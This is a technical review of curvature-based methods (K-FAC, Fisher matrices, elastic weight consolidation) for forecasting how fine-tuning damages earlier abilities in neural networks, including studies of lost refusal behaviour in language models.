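K-FAC relies on the fact that a layer multiplies its input a by a weight matrix W, so the gradient with respect to W is the outer product baᵀ, where b is the gradient at the layer's output. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), which applies the method to models of up to 52 billion parameters, derives it in two steps. The first treats different layers as unrelated, which leaves one block per layer. The second treats a and b as independent, so that the block becomes the Kronecker product of A, the average of aaᵀ, and S, the average of bbᵀ. A Kronecker product multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other, so two matrices with 17 million entries each can replace a block with 280 trillion.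 If fine-tuning changes the layer's weights by a matrix D, the layer's contribution to the forecast is half the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of DᵀSDA, which can be calculated without constructing the large block.

EK-FAC, or eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC, keeps the eigenvectors that K-FAC produces but recomputes the curvature along each one. This corrects some of the error from assuming that a and b are independent. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* applied EK-FAC only to the multilayer-perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately, and ignored the attention layers, which pass information between tokens. Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch*, warn that K-FAC has many variants, that existing software often leaves the details undocumented, and that bugs are hard to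 catch. Two forecasts described as using K-FAC may therefore be based on different matrices.

Random projection compresses each example's gradient by multiplying it by a random matrix. Dot products between compressed vectors roughly equal those between the original vectors, and the Fisher forecast needs only dot products, since ΔᵀFΔ is the average squared dot product between the update and the gradients for sampled answers. With 10,000 numbers per compressed gradient, the typical error in a dot product is about 1% of the product of the two vectors' lengths. In a space of billions of dimensions, the true dot product between an update and a gradient can easily be smaller in magnitude than this error, in which case the estimate is mostly noise.

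Other methods use only Hessian-vector products (H times a chosen direction), which Granziol and Juarev also computed. Power iteration repeatedly multiplies a random direction by H, which turns it toward the steepest direction. The Lanczos method combines the intermediate results to find several extreme eigenvalues at once. Kiselev and Grabovoy (2026), in *Curvature-Aligned Probing for Local Loss-Landscape Stabilization*, use power iteration to find the steepest directions of a small language model. The computation grows with the number of directions times the number of iterations. Hutchinson's method estimates the sum of all the eigenvalues by averaging vᵀHv over random vectors v whose entries are 1 or −1. That sum gives the average curvature, but not the curvature along any particular update.

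Once the update is known, one Hessian-vector product gives the curvature along it without any diagonal or block approximation, so the only error comes from the choice and size of the data sample. There is therefore little reason to use K-FAC for an estimate made after training. The compressed matrices are useful before training, when there are many possible updates to score, and during training, when a constraint has to be applied at every step.

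### What a diagonal loses

The diagonal is the simplest approximation, and it ignores every interaction between weights. Suppose that

H = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]].

The update (0.1, 0.1) raises the loss by ½(0.01 + 0.01 + 2 × 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.019. For the update (0.1, −0.1), the last term changes sign, so the loss rises by 0.001. Using only the diagonal gives 0.01 for both updates, which understates the first increase by almost half and overstates the second tenfold. The diagonal therefore can't be used to rank the updates, even though the first raises the loss nineteen times as much as the second.

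This happens whenever two weights feed the same output, because the effects of raising both add up, while the effects of raising one and lowering the other nearly cancel. The error grows with the number of interacting weights. If a hundred weights interacted this strongly, raising each by 0.1 would increase the loss by 45, but the diagonal would predict an increase of 0.5. Fine-tuning is likely to produce such coordinated changes. Peng and colleagues found that new-task updates were concentrated in a few of the old task's steepest directions, and a diagonal can't represent a steep direction that combines many weights.

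### Curvature between layers

K-FAC includes interactions within a layer but sets those between layers to zero. If the two weights in the example belonged to different layers, K-FAC would have the same error as the diagonal. When an update changes layer P by Δ_P and layer Q by Δ_Q, the quadratic forecast is the sum of the forecasts for each layer alone plus Δ_PᵀH_PQΔ_Q, where H_PQ is the part of H that pairs weights in P with weights in Q. This term is the extra damage from making both changes together, and it can be negative.

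In *Scalable Kronecker-Fisher Approximation* (September 2026), Yusupov, Cherniuk and Frolov tested whether curvature between layers predicts such excess damage. They arranged the gradient of a group of layers into one large matrix and approximated the Fisher as a sum of a few Kronecker products that span all the layers. They then replaced the approximation's diagonal with the exact values. Memory use grows in proportion to the number of weights, and the simplest version took about 40 minutes on one GPU for a model with a billion parameters.

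They then damaged four language models, with 350 million to 7 billion parameters, by rounding weights to four bits or setting half of them to zero. They did this to one type of layer at a time, then to pairs of types, and subtracted the two separate increases in perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from the joint increase. Among pairs of an attention layer and an MLP layer, those with the largest excess also had the strongest coupling in the approximation. These pairs involved the value projection, which produces the information that attention passes between tokens. In another test, they damaged all the MLP layers and fine-tuned one attention layer to compensate. Fine-tuning the value projection recovered the most.

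The matrix behind these results is a rough approximation of the Hessian. On a network with 8,000 weights, small enough to compute the true Hessian, the best version of the approximation explained only 42% of the Hessian's variation. The matrix is also an empirical Fisher. Yusupov and colleagues justify this choice by assuming that trained models are near a minimum, the argument that Kunstner and colleagues dispute. The comparison relies on matching heat maps of average curvature, so it supports a ranking of layer pairs but not a forecast of how large the excess will be.

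The output projection, which writes the result of attention back into the model's main stream of information, was an exception. It had low curvature, yet compressing it together with other layers did notable damage. Yusupov and colleagues suspect that the compression disturbed a few unusually large signals in a way that a local quadratic can't capture. The ranking also changed under heavier damage. In OPT-350M, setting 90% of the value projection's weights to zero lowered average accuracy by 1.2 points, while doing the same to the query projection, another part of attention, lowered it by 3.4 points.

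Fine-tuning may depend on cross-layer curvature even more than compression does. Rounding errors in different layers are largely uncorrelated, so many of the cross-layer terms should cancel. Fine-tuning moves all the layers together to reduce one loss, so there is no reason to expect the same cancellation.

### One matrix for each behavior

Each dataset has its own reference loss and therefore its own matrix. Ikram and colleagues, for example, compute theirs on Wikipedia samples and for only five layers. Their matrix describes how sensitive the loss on encyclopedic prose is to changes in those layers, and those sensitivities may not hold for arithmetic or refusals.

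Pooling the data does not solve the problem, because the matrix for a mixture is the weighted average of the matrices for its parts. If refusals make up a thousandth of the mixture, their matrix gets a thousandth of the weight, and their steep directions can become undetectable in the average. In the earlier example, the two behaviors had curvatures of (100, 1) and (1, 100) along the two weights, so pooling them in equal parts gives 50.5 along both. For the update (0.01, 0.1), the pooled matrix forecasts a rise of about 0.26. This is accurate for the average of the two losses, but it does not show that one behavior's loss rises by 0.01 and the other's by 0.5.

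A developer who wanted separate forecasts for the nine benchmarks that Abro and Tahir used would need nine matrices. With K-FAC, that means storing about 60 billion numbers for the 3.4-billion-weight model above. If the developer already had a predicted update, they would only need to keep nine sets of reference data and compute one Hessian-vector product on each.

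## Elastic weight consolidation: curvature used as a penalty

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) uses the quadratic forecast during training. While a network learns a new task, EWC adds a penalty to the training loss that estimates the damage to an old task. The penalty discourages changes to weights that matter to the old task and leaves the other weights free to change. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced the method in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. Many later methods build on it, and several groups now use similar penalties to protect safety training. EWC often reduces forgetting, but this is weaker evidence than it seems for the Fisher matrix's ability to predict forgetting.

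### From Bayes' rule to a penalty

The derivation treats training as a search for the most probable weights given the data. Suppose a network learns task A from data D_A and then task B from data D_B. By Bayes' rule,

log p(θ | D_A, D_B) = log p(D_B | θ) + log p(θ | D_A) + constant.

The first term on the right is minus the loss on task B, summed over its examples. The second comes from the posterior after task A, which gives the probability of every setting of the weights given A's data. With the exact posterior, one could discard A's data and still learn B as if both datasets were present. A real network's posterior is far too complicated to store, so EWC approximates it. *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation* (Huszár, 2017) sets out the steps of the approximation.

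1. Training on A ends at weights θ*, which the derivation takes to be a minimum of −log p(θ | D_A). The gradient is zero there, so near θ* the function is roughly ½(θ − θ*)ᵀH(θ − θ*) plus a constant. This amounts to replacing the posterior with a Gaussian distribution centered on θ*.
2. If the network predicts A's answers almost perfectly, H is close to N_A × F, where N_A is the number of examples in A and F is the Fisher matrix.
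3. EWC keeps only the diagonal entries of F, written Fᵢ.
4. A strength λ, which the developer tunes, replaces N_A.

Training on task B then minimizes

L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)².

The update is θ − θ*, so the penalty is λ times the quadratic forecast for task A, with the diagonal of F as the matrix.

If L_B is an average over B's examples, the derivation implies that λ should be N_A divided by N_B, the number of examples in B, which is 1 for datasets of equal size. In practice the best value can be much larger. In *From Weights to Features*, Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026) tried four values of λ on a series of language tasks with 5,000 training examples each, and 100 worked best. Some of the gap between 1 and 100 may come from the way they scaled the Fisher values. Tuning λ hides such differences, as it did in van de Ven's tests.

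EWC normally uses the empirical Fisher. *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (Wiest, 2026) shows that this version also follows from a different goal, keeping the loss on each old example unchanged. To first order, the average squared change in those losses is ΔᵀFΔ, where F is the empirical Fisher. Examples that the model fits well contribute very little to F, so the penalty does little to protect them, even though later training can still make the model forget them. One such example would be a harmful request that a safety-trained model refuses with near certainty.

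### The original experiments

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on permuted MNIST, a series of tasks made from images of handwritten digits. Each task scrambles the pixels of every image in its own fixed way, so the tasks are equally hard but need different solutions. With ordinary training, performance on task A fell as soon as training on task B began and kept falling as more tasks followed. An L2 penalty, which penalizes a given change equally for every weight, preserved performance on task A much better but kept the network from learning task B properly. With EWC, the network learned task B well and still performed well on task A.

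To test whether different tasks relied on the same weights, they then scaled each task's Fisher matrix so that its diagonal summed to 1 and measured the overlap between pairs of matrices. For scaled diagonal matrices F and F′, the overlap is Σ√(FᵢF′ᵢ), which is 0 if the tasks depend on entirely different weights and 1 if the matrices are identical. For the two behaviors in the earlier example, with curvatures of (100, 1) and (1, 100), it is about 0.2. When two tasks differed only in an 8 × 8 square of scrambled pixels, the overlap was high throughout the network. When the scrambled square was 26 × 26, almost the whole image, the overlap was low in the early layers and higher near the output, where both tasks use the same ten labels. This measure does not forecast forgetting, because it compares two tasks the network has already learned and does not involve an update.

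A harder test used ten Atari games at a time, with the network switching between them in random order. Kirkpatrick and colleagues scored human-level play on each game as 1 and capped scores there, so the maximum total was 10. The total stayed below 1 with ordinary training. With EWC, the network learned to play several games, though not as well as ten separate networks.

To find out why EWC fell short, Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network on one game, added random noise to its weights and recorded the score. Noise that was weaker on weights with high Fisher values did less harm than evenly spread noise, so the diagonal of the Fisher matrix did identify important weights. But noise confined to directions that should have had no effect, according to the Fisher matrix, did as much harm as the noise shaped by the Fisher values. They concluded that their method was overconfident about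 which weights were unimportant. A forecast based on the same matrix could therefore be right about which weights matter most and still miss real damage. However, the test used random noise, and Peng and colleagues found that real updates concentrate in steep directions.

### Penalties for a third task

For a third task, C, Kirkpatrick and colleagues suggest keeping a separate penalty for each earlier task, centered on the network's weights at the end of that task. Huszár objects that this counts task A twice. The network learned task B under a penalty for moving away from A's solution, so a penalty centered on the weights after B already includes A's influence. Applying the derivation again gives a single penalty, centered on the latest weights, with the Fisher values of all earlier tasks added together.

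The difference shows up even with one weight. Suppose the loss for A is lowest at 0, the loss for B is lowest at 1, and both have a curvature of 1. Learning B with a penalty for A leaves the weight at 0.5, which minimizes the sum of the two losses. Huszár's single penalty is centered on 0.5 and has a curvature of 2, so it matches that sum up to a constant. The two separate penalties also have a total curvature of 2, but their sum is centered on 0.25, as if A counted three times as much as B.

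Huszár notes that giving later tasks larger values of λ can offset this bias, so researchers who tune λ automatically may never notice it. The objection doesn't apply to a developer who fine-tunes a model only once. Huszár also derives a version for several rounds of fine-tuning, with a separate, correctly centered penalty for each task. A developer could use these penalties to estimate how performance on each old task changes, which a single combined penalty doesn't allow.

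### Results in language models

Ning and colleagues tested EWC on language models trained on a series of tasks with LoRA. In the table, retention is the average share of each task's initial score that the model still had at the end, and new-task score is the average score right after training on each task.

| Model and tasks | Penalty | Retention | New-task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B, eight varied tasks | none | 0.693 | 0.564 |
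| | EWC | 0.896 | 0.584 |
| Gemma-2 9B, ten biomedical tasks | none | 0.745 | 0.667 |
| | EWC | 0.747 | 0.653 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, eight varied tasks | none | 0.918 | 0.607 |
| | EWC | 0.973 | 0.578 |

On the varied tasks, EWC prevented about two thirds of Gemma's forgetting without reducing new learning. On the biomedical tasks, where Ning and colleagues reused the same λ, EWC barely changed retention. Llama forgot less with EWC but also learned less. Raising λ from 100 to 10,000 on Gemma's varied tasks increased retention to 0.991 but cut the new-task score to 0.412.

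Ning and colleagues attribute this trade-off partly to each weight serving many unrelated purposes. To test this, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a model's internal activity into features that mostly respond to one concept each. They selected the 5% of neurons with the highest Fisher values for one task and measured how much protecting those neurons would also constrain various features. Features important to a different task were constrained 91% to 96% as much as features important to the protected task. If Fisher values distinguish so poorly between tasks, forecasts based on them may also fail to identify which of two behaviors is at risk. However, the test covered groups of neurons, and the curvature along a particular update could still differ greatly between tasks.

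### Protecting safety training

In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) treat the decline in a model's safety after fine-tuning as a case of forgetting. They trained LLaMA2-7B to refuse harmful requests and then fine-tuned it with LoRA on harmless data for one of three tasks: grade-school math (GSM8K), classifying the sentiment of movie reviews (SST2), or writing code. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with six continual-learning methods. They measured safety by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that drew an unsafe answer.

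| Method | Attack success: math (%) | Attack success: reviews (%) | Attack success: code (%) | Score: math (%) | Score: reviews (%) | Score: code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 | 6.2 | 46.4 | 24.8 | 95.4 | 20.7 |
| EWC | 44.8 | 1.6 | 8.7 | 23.8 | 92.2 | 8.5 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 2.7 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 20.4 | 94.5 | 18.9 |
| Dark Experience Replay | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 22.0 | 94.4 | 18.9 |
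| Refresh Learning | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 22.0 | 87.3 | 20.1 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 22.6 | 95.4 | 20.7 |
| MagMax | 16.0 | 2.2 | 9.3 | 22.8 | 90.4 | 14.6 |

EWC lowered the attack success rate on all three tasks, but among the six methods it ranked last on math, fifth on code and tied for third on reviews. Its biggest proportional improvement was on code, where the model also lost more than half of its score on the new task. The model may have been safer there partly because it learned less. Dark Experience Replay, Refresh Learning and A-GEM reuse stored safety examples during fine-tuning. Learning without Forgetting stores none and penalizes changes in the model's internal activity on the new data. Alssum and colleagues left EWC out of their later tests, where they mixed harmful examples into the training data.

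In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues studied three guard models, which screen requests before they reach another model. They fine-tuned each on 2,000 ordinary instructions and tested it on 20 harmful prompts. IBM's Granite Guardian refused 17 of the prompts before fine-tuning. Afterwards it refused none and gave unclear answers to all 20. With a "Fisher-weighted" penalty, it refused 15. WildGuard refused seven at first, one after fine-tuning and four with the penalty. LlamaGuard-3 refused only one at first, three after fine-tuning and five with the penalty.

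These results provide little evidence about curvature, despite the penalty's name. The penalty limits changes in the model's activity along 32 directions chosen to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. It weights each direction by the average squared activity along it, whereas a Fisher matrix would use gradients. The published results also don't include a version that weights all 32 directions equally, so they don't show whether the weighting helped.

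### Why a working penalty is weak evidence for a forecast

Even a penalty based on completely wrong curvature can reduce forgetting. Suppose a model has two weights, which both start at 0, where the old task's loss is at its minimum. That loss has a curvature of 100 along the first weight and 1 along the second. The new task's loss is ½(w₁ − 1)² + ½(w₂ − 1)², which starts at 1. The table shows where training ends with different penalties. In the last row, the strength of the L2 penalty is set so that the model learns as much of the new task as it does with EWC.

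| Penalty | Final weights | Rise in old loss | Remaining new loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | 50.5 | 0 |
| EWC, correct values (100, 1) | (0.01, 0.50) | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| EWC, swapped values (1, 100) | (0.50, 0.01) | 12.5 | 0.62 |
| L2, same strength for both weights | (0.22, 0.22) | 2.3 | 0.62 |

With the values swapped, EWC protects the wrong weight but still prevents three quarters of the damage. Researchers who compared it only with ordinary training would call it a success. The mistake is clear from the L2 row. For the same amount of new learning, the swapped penalty does five times as much damage as L2, while the correct penalty does about one eighteenth as much as L2.

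The swapped penalty works as well as it does because any such penalty shrinks the update. *Forget About It* (2025) shows that a gradient step on the EWC penalty alone moves each weight partway back toward its starting value. If all the Fisher values were equal, this would just shrink the whole update. Shrinking can be very effective without curvature information. Abro and Tahir restored most of Qwen's lost math ability by averaging its old and new weights, which halves the update.

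The most informative test therefore compares EWC with L2 when both have learned the new task equally well. EWC did better than L2 in Kirkpatrick and colleagues' comparison on scrambled digits, but they show only one L2 setting, which was too strong for the network to learn task B properly. A weaker L2 penalty might have done better. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a replication with the same title as the original paper, also tested both methods on scrambled and rotated digits. They confirm that EWC greatly reduces forgetting compared with ordinary training, though the network learns new tasks slightly less well.

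Alyamac, Janmeda and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Task Granularity on Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning*, found that EWC and L2 gave similar results on a small image-recognition problem. In one experiment, a network learned to tell vehicles from reptiles and then to recognize ten specific kinds. Strong L2 penalties hurt its performance, while EWC gave stable results at every strength they tried, which they take as evidence for Fisher weighting. But without any penalty, the network improved slightly on the first task, so there was no forgetting to prevent. EWC may have been stable only because small Fisher values made its penalty too weak to matter. When the network learned the tasks in the opposite order, it did forget, and neither penalty helped much. All these results are from a single random seed.

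Neither Ning and colleagues nor Alssum and colleagues included an L2 penalty. Ning and colleagues tested two other methods, Synaptic Intelligence and Memory Aware Synapses, which estimate the importance of weights differently. According to their paper, *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning* (2020) showed that both estimates are approximately the square root of the Fisher values. A weight with 10,000 times the curvature of another would then get only 100 times the penalty. Yet on Gemma's varied tasks, the two methods had retentions of 0.891 and 0.863, close to EWC's 0.896. The exact ratios between the values matter for a forecast, but evidently not much for protection.

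A penalty can also work badly even if the curvature is right. Sometimes a model can learn the new task only by moving in directions that sharply raise the old task's loss. Any penalty weak enough to allow the learning then also allows the damage, which a forecast from the same matrix would correctly predict. EWC's poor protection of refusals during math training therefore doesn't show that the Fisher matrix is useless for forecasting damage to refusals.

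A better test is to compute the penalty without applying it, as Kwapong did for small image networks. Researchers who use EWC on language models could run the same test. They already have the Fisher values and usually train an unpenalized model as a baseline, so they would only need to compute the penalty for that model's update and compare it with the measured rise in loss on each old task.

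## How far from the starting weights the quadratic forecast holds

The fourth premise of a curvature forecast is that the update stays where the quadratic holds. Researchers can test this by computing ½ΔᵀHΔ for a finished update and comparing it with the measured rise in the reference loss. This shows how accurate a forecast could be if the developer predicted the update perfectly. In small models, the estimate is fairly good for short updates. For longer ones it is usually too high, but it can also be far too low.

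### A test on small language models

In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues trained language models with 60 million weights on 12 to 192 billion tokens of web text. They then fine-tuned each model on code from the StarCoder dataset at many learning rates (the learning rate sets the size of each training step). For each run, they computed ½ΔᵀHΔ from the actual update Δ and the Hessian H of the loss on web text, then compared this prediction with the measured web-text loss.

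The quadratic prediction was usually too high. It was close to the measured loss at small fine-tuning learning rates, and the gap widened as the rate increased. The overestimate was also much larger for models pretrained on many tokens than for those pretrained on few, where it was slight. Watts and colleagues describe the quadratic as a rough upper bound on the loss after fine-tuning, but this is a pattern in their data, and no theorem guarantees it for other models. The largest-eigenvalue bound doesn't guarantee it either, because it limits only the quadratic term, not the loss itself.

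An estimate that tends to be too high would give a developer more false alarms than missed damage. But the test covers only one kind of fine-tuning data and one very broad reference loss, so it doesn't show whether the quadratic can predict which of several behaviors will suffer most. The estimate was also least accurate for the longest-trained models, which are the most realistic. They were trained on 3,200 tokens per weight, a ratio similar to that of OLMo-2-1B, a released model with about a billion weights that was trained on 4 trillion tokens.

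### Why the estimate is often too high

A quadratic rises more and more steeply, whereas the damage to a behavior often levels off. Suppose the loss rises by 1 − exp(−50x²) at a distance x from the starting weights. The curvature at x = 0 is 100, so the quadratic forecast is 50x².

| Distance x | Actual rise | Quadratic forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 12.5 |

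The forecast is nearly exact at the shortest distance, about a quarter too high at the second and more than twelve times too high at the third.

The usual loss for language models has no maximum, but once the model is confidently wrong, the loss rises almost in proportion to further drops in the right answer's score. Suppose a model gives two possible answers equal probability, and fine-tuning then lowers the score of the right answer by 10 relative to the other. The loss rises by 9.3, while the gradient and curvature terms together predict 17.5. The prediction is too high because the curvature term keeps growing with the square of the change in score.

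Leveling off can also make the forecast rank behaviors in the wrong order. If the damage to two behaviors levels off at different heights, the one with the larger forecast may end up less damaged. A fine-tuning run that badly damages several behaviors is therefore hard to forecast from curvature, even though it is the kind a developer would most want to foresee.

This problem does not arise with every change to the weights. The loss increase in Hu and colleagues' rounding experiment, for example, showed no sign of leveling off.

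### Measured errors in image networks

In *Towards Guarantees for Parameter Isolation in Continual Learning*, Lanzillotta, Singh and colleagues (2023) reported the size of the errors. They trained a network on five tasks in turn, each of which was to recognize handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. The network had about 18,000 weights, few enough for them to compute the full Hessian. They predicted the rise in loss on earlier tasks using the gradient term alone, the curvature term alone and both together.

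| Earlier tasks | Learning rate | Distance moved | Measured forgetting | Error, gradient only | Error, curvature only | Error, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest one | 0.00001 | 0.71 | 0.018 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| All | 0.00001 | 1.23 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Latest one | 0.01 | 5.48 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| All | 0.01 | 8.19 | 2.26 | 2.33 | 1.49 | 1.55 |

These are averages, and individual errors varied widely. The error with both terms was ten times as large at the longest distance as at the two middle ones. But the forecast was least useful at the shortest distance, where its average error was almost three times the forgetting, so predicting no forgetting would have been more accurate. The error was 40% to 50% of the forgetting at the two middle distances and about 70% at the longest.

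The gradient term alone was useless, since its error exceeded the average forgetting in every row. Adding it to the curvature term helped at the low learning rate but not at the high one, likely because training with such small steps stopped short of a minimum and left a slope for the gradient term to capture. Lanzillotta and colleagues suggest another reason, that curvature settles earlier in training than the gradient and so gives steadier estimates over a wider region.

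They also tested a ResNet-18 network with about half a million weights on 20 tasks made from CIFAR-100, a set of labeled photographs. The network was too large to compute the full Hessian, so they approximated it with its steepest eigenvectors. The average distance was 2.15 and the average forgetting was 0.57. The two-term forecast had an error of 0.60 with 10 eigenvectors, slightly worse than predicting no forgetting, and 0.21 with 40.

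The updates were the same in both cases, so the improvement came entirely from a better matrix. A bad forecast can therefore be the fault of the matrix, even if the update is still within the region where the quadratic holds. The good result with 40 eigenvectors doesn't prove that the update stayed in that region, because each further eigenvector with positive curvature can only raise the estimate, and the full Hessian's estimate might have been too high.

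### Damage that the quadratic misses

Another experiment in the same paper shows the opposite error. Lanzillotta and colleagues removed the part of each training step that lay along the steepest eigenvectors of earlier digit tasks, using enough eigenvectors to account for 99% of the sum of the squared eigenvalues. The quadratic forecast of forgetting is small because the resulting updates avoid nearly all the steep directions. The network did forget little at the low learning rate, but at the high one it forgot about as much as with ordinary training, because a long enough move caused forgetting even along directions that looked flat from the starting weights.

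The curvature at the starting weights doesn't determine how far from them the loss begins to climb faster than the quadratic forecast. The functions x² and x² + (x/0.2)⁸ have the same curvature at x = 0, so the quadratic forecast is x² for both. For the second function, the forecast is 0.010 at x = 0.1, where the actual value is about 0.014, and 0.16 at x = 0.4, where the actual value is about 256.

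The loss can take this shape whenever a language model is confident. Suppose a model gives the right one of two answers a probability of 0.99. If fine-tuning lowers that answer's relative score by 0.92, its probability falls to 0.975 and the loss rises by 0.015, close to the 0.013 predicted by the gradient and curvature terms together. If the score falls ten times as far, the probability drops to 0.01 and the loss rises by 4.6, but the predicted rise is only 0.51. The quadratic can therefore greatly understate a large loss of safety in a model that refuses a harmful request with near certainty.

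### Safety and capability basins

To test what happens further from the starting weights, Peng, Chen and colleagues, in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, added random changes of increasing size to the weights of LLaMA2-7B-chat and measured how often harmful requests succeeded. The model stayed as safe as before up to a certain size of change, beyond which its safety collapsed abruptly. They call the safe region a "safety basin", and they found it with two sets of harmful requests and two ways of judging the answers. Accuracy on three subjects from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, followed a very different pattern.

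In *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) found basins for capabilities as well. They tested language ability, math, coding and safety in three models with seven to eight billion weights. As the weights moved in a random direction, each ability stayed nearly constant and then disappeared quickly. The basin for basic language ability was the largest, and the others lay inside it. In Llama and Qwen, the safety basin was about as large as the basic one, and the coding basin was smaller. In Mistral, the safety basin was much smaller than the basic one. Chen and colleagues rescaled each test's results to run from 0 to 1, which may partly explain why their curves for different abilities look more alike than those in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*.

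The direction of the change mattered enormously. Chen and colleagues used training to search for the most harmful direction, and along it all the abilities had already vanished at the smallest distance they tested. They then followed three fine-tuning directions from Qwen2.5-7B, scaling each to the same lengths as the random changes:

- The direction toward Qwen's own long-context version behaved much like a random one, with a wide safe region.
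- Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, gave a narrower basin with steeper sides.
- Ten steps of training on harmful requests gave a direction along which the model rapidly lost all its abilities and answered only with phrases such as "Sure, here is".

Because of the scaling, these curves show the shape of the loss landscape along each direction, not the damage at the point where fine-tuning stopped.

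These maps plot test scores rather than losses, so they give limited evidence about how well the quadratic fits. As the loss rises smoothly, a score can stay level while the right answer remains the most probable, then drop suddenly when another answer becomes more probable. The scores can therefore form a basin even if the loss is exactly quadratic. In that case the forecast of the loss would be right, and the error would come from using it to predict behavior.

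Chen and colleagues also derive a guarantee from the size of a basin without using curvature at all. It applies to a model with random noise of standard deviation σ added to each weight. If that model's average score is p on a scale from 0 to 1, then after an update of length d the average is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For safety in Qwen2.5-7B, they find that p is at least 0.9 when σ is 0.003.

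The guarantee is extremely weak because it covers every direction, including the worst. If fine-tuning changed each of seven billion weights by one ten-millionth, d would be about 0.008, and the guaranteed score would be below 0.1. Yet the model tolerates noise with a length of about 250. One can therefore infer very little about safety from distance without also knowing the direction.

A developer with a predicted update can check directly whether it crosses the edge of a basin by adding it to the weights and measuring the reference loss. This takes one forward pass over the reference data, which is less computation than a Hessian-vector product, and it has no Taylor error. The quadratic forecast still helps when there are many candidate updates to score.

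### The edge of the quadratic region

Lanzillotta, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Local vs Global Continual Learning*, tried to find how far the quadratic stays accurate. They trained a ResNet-18 on pairs of image classes from CIFAR-10, then moved its weights along the steepest eigenvectors and along random directions. At each distance, they divided the change in loss along an eigenvector by the change along a random direction. The ratio fell to 1 at a distance of about 1,000, and they concluded that the quadratic is reasonably accurate in a large neighborhood.

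The ratio is weak evidence that the quadratic forecast still holds. If the starting weights were at the minimum of an exact quadratic, the ratio would be the same at every distance, but their measured ratio rose and then fell. A ratio above 1 shows that steep directions still raise the loss more than average, which can remain true long after the loss has stopped following the quadratic.

The same paper compares continual-learning methods at different learning rates. Three of them, including EWC, rely on information recorded at the old task's solution, and these forgot least at a learning rate of 0.001 or lower in seven of eight cases across the datasets. Three methods that the paper classes as independent of the old solution did so in five of nine. The difference fits the idea that a local approximation fails over long distances, but it is not large. The exception in the first group was EWC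 on CIFAR-10, which had its lowest average forgetting at a learning rate of 0.05, though the results there varied greatly between runs.

### Flattening a model before fine-tuning

If curvature along the update causes forgetting, a flatter starting model should forget less. Watts and colleagues tested this with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a training method that favors flat regions. At each step, SAM moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. This roughly doubles the computation.

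They compared SAM with AdamW, a standard training method, on models with 60 million weights trained on 192 billion tokens. After fine-tuning on code to the same loss, the loss on web text had risen by about 0.5 for the AdamW model and 0.1 for the SAM model. SAM still led to less forgetting when they compared models with equal pretraining losses, so less thorough pretraining was not the only reason for its advantage. The SAM model also had lower curvature along the fine-tuning update. Raising the learning rate in pretraining and shortening the final phase in which it declines also reduced forgetting, and both changes are simpler than using SAM.

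At a larger scale, they trained OLMo-2-1B on 50 billion more tokens with either SAM or AdamW. Before fine-tuning, the two versions performed almost equally, with average scores of 42.9 and 43.2 on ten benchmarks. They then fine-tuned both on four datasets and again compared them at equal fine-tuning loss.

| Fine-tuning data | Subject | Reduction in forgetting with SAM |
|---|---|---|
| MetaMath | math | 31% |
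| StackMathQA | math | 22% |
| Tülu-3 | following instructions | 35% |
| MusicPile | music | none, according to the paper's conclusion |

Watts and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that SAM helped on all four datasets, which contradicts their conclusion about MusicPile.

SAM also cut the damage from rounding the weights to four bits by 40%. Most of this reduction came from grade-school math, where the SAM version scored 35.2 after rounding and the AdamW version scored 21.6. That difference accounts for about 80% of SAM's total advantage across the ten benchmarks.

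These experiments are better evidence that curvature contributes to forgetting than the success of a penalty such as EWC is, because the fine-tuning itself was unconstrained. But they don't amount to a forecast, since Watts and colleagues needed the finished update to measure the curvature along it, and SAM flattens the model without reference to any particular fine-tuning task. SAM models were also more robust to random noise. The results suggest that a flatter model is generally safer to fine-tune, but a developer can't use them to predict which abilities of a given model are at risk.

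### Curvature that changes during training

A forecast uses the curvature at the starting weights, but training can change that curvature. In the models with 60 million weights, the curvature along the fine-tuning update increased with the amount of pretraining, but more slowly with SAM. A developer who measured curvature on an early version of a model would probably underestimate the sensitivity of the final version.

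The data used in fine-tuning can also affect later curvature. *A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility*, a 2026 workshop paper, examines how further training on pretraining data erases what a model learned in fine-tuning. The experiments fine-tuned Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million weights, on different mixtures of fine-tuning and pretraining data. The paper splits the change in fine-tuning loss at each step of the later training into a gradient term and a curvature term. When the mixture had contained more fine-tuning data, the curvature term mattered more and the loss curved more sharply along the later updates. Curvature could therefore erase what the model had learned even when the gradients of the two kinds of data didn't conflict.

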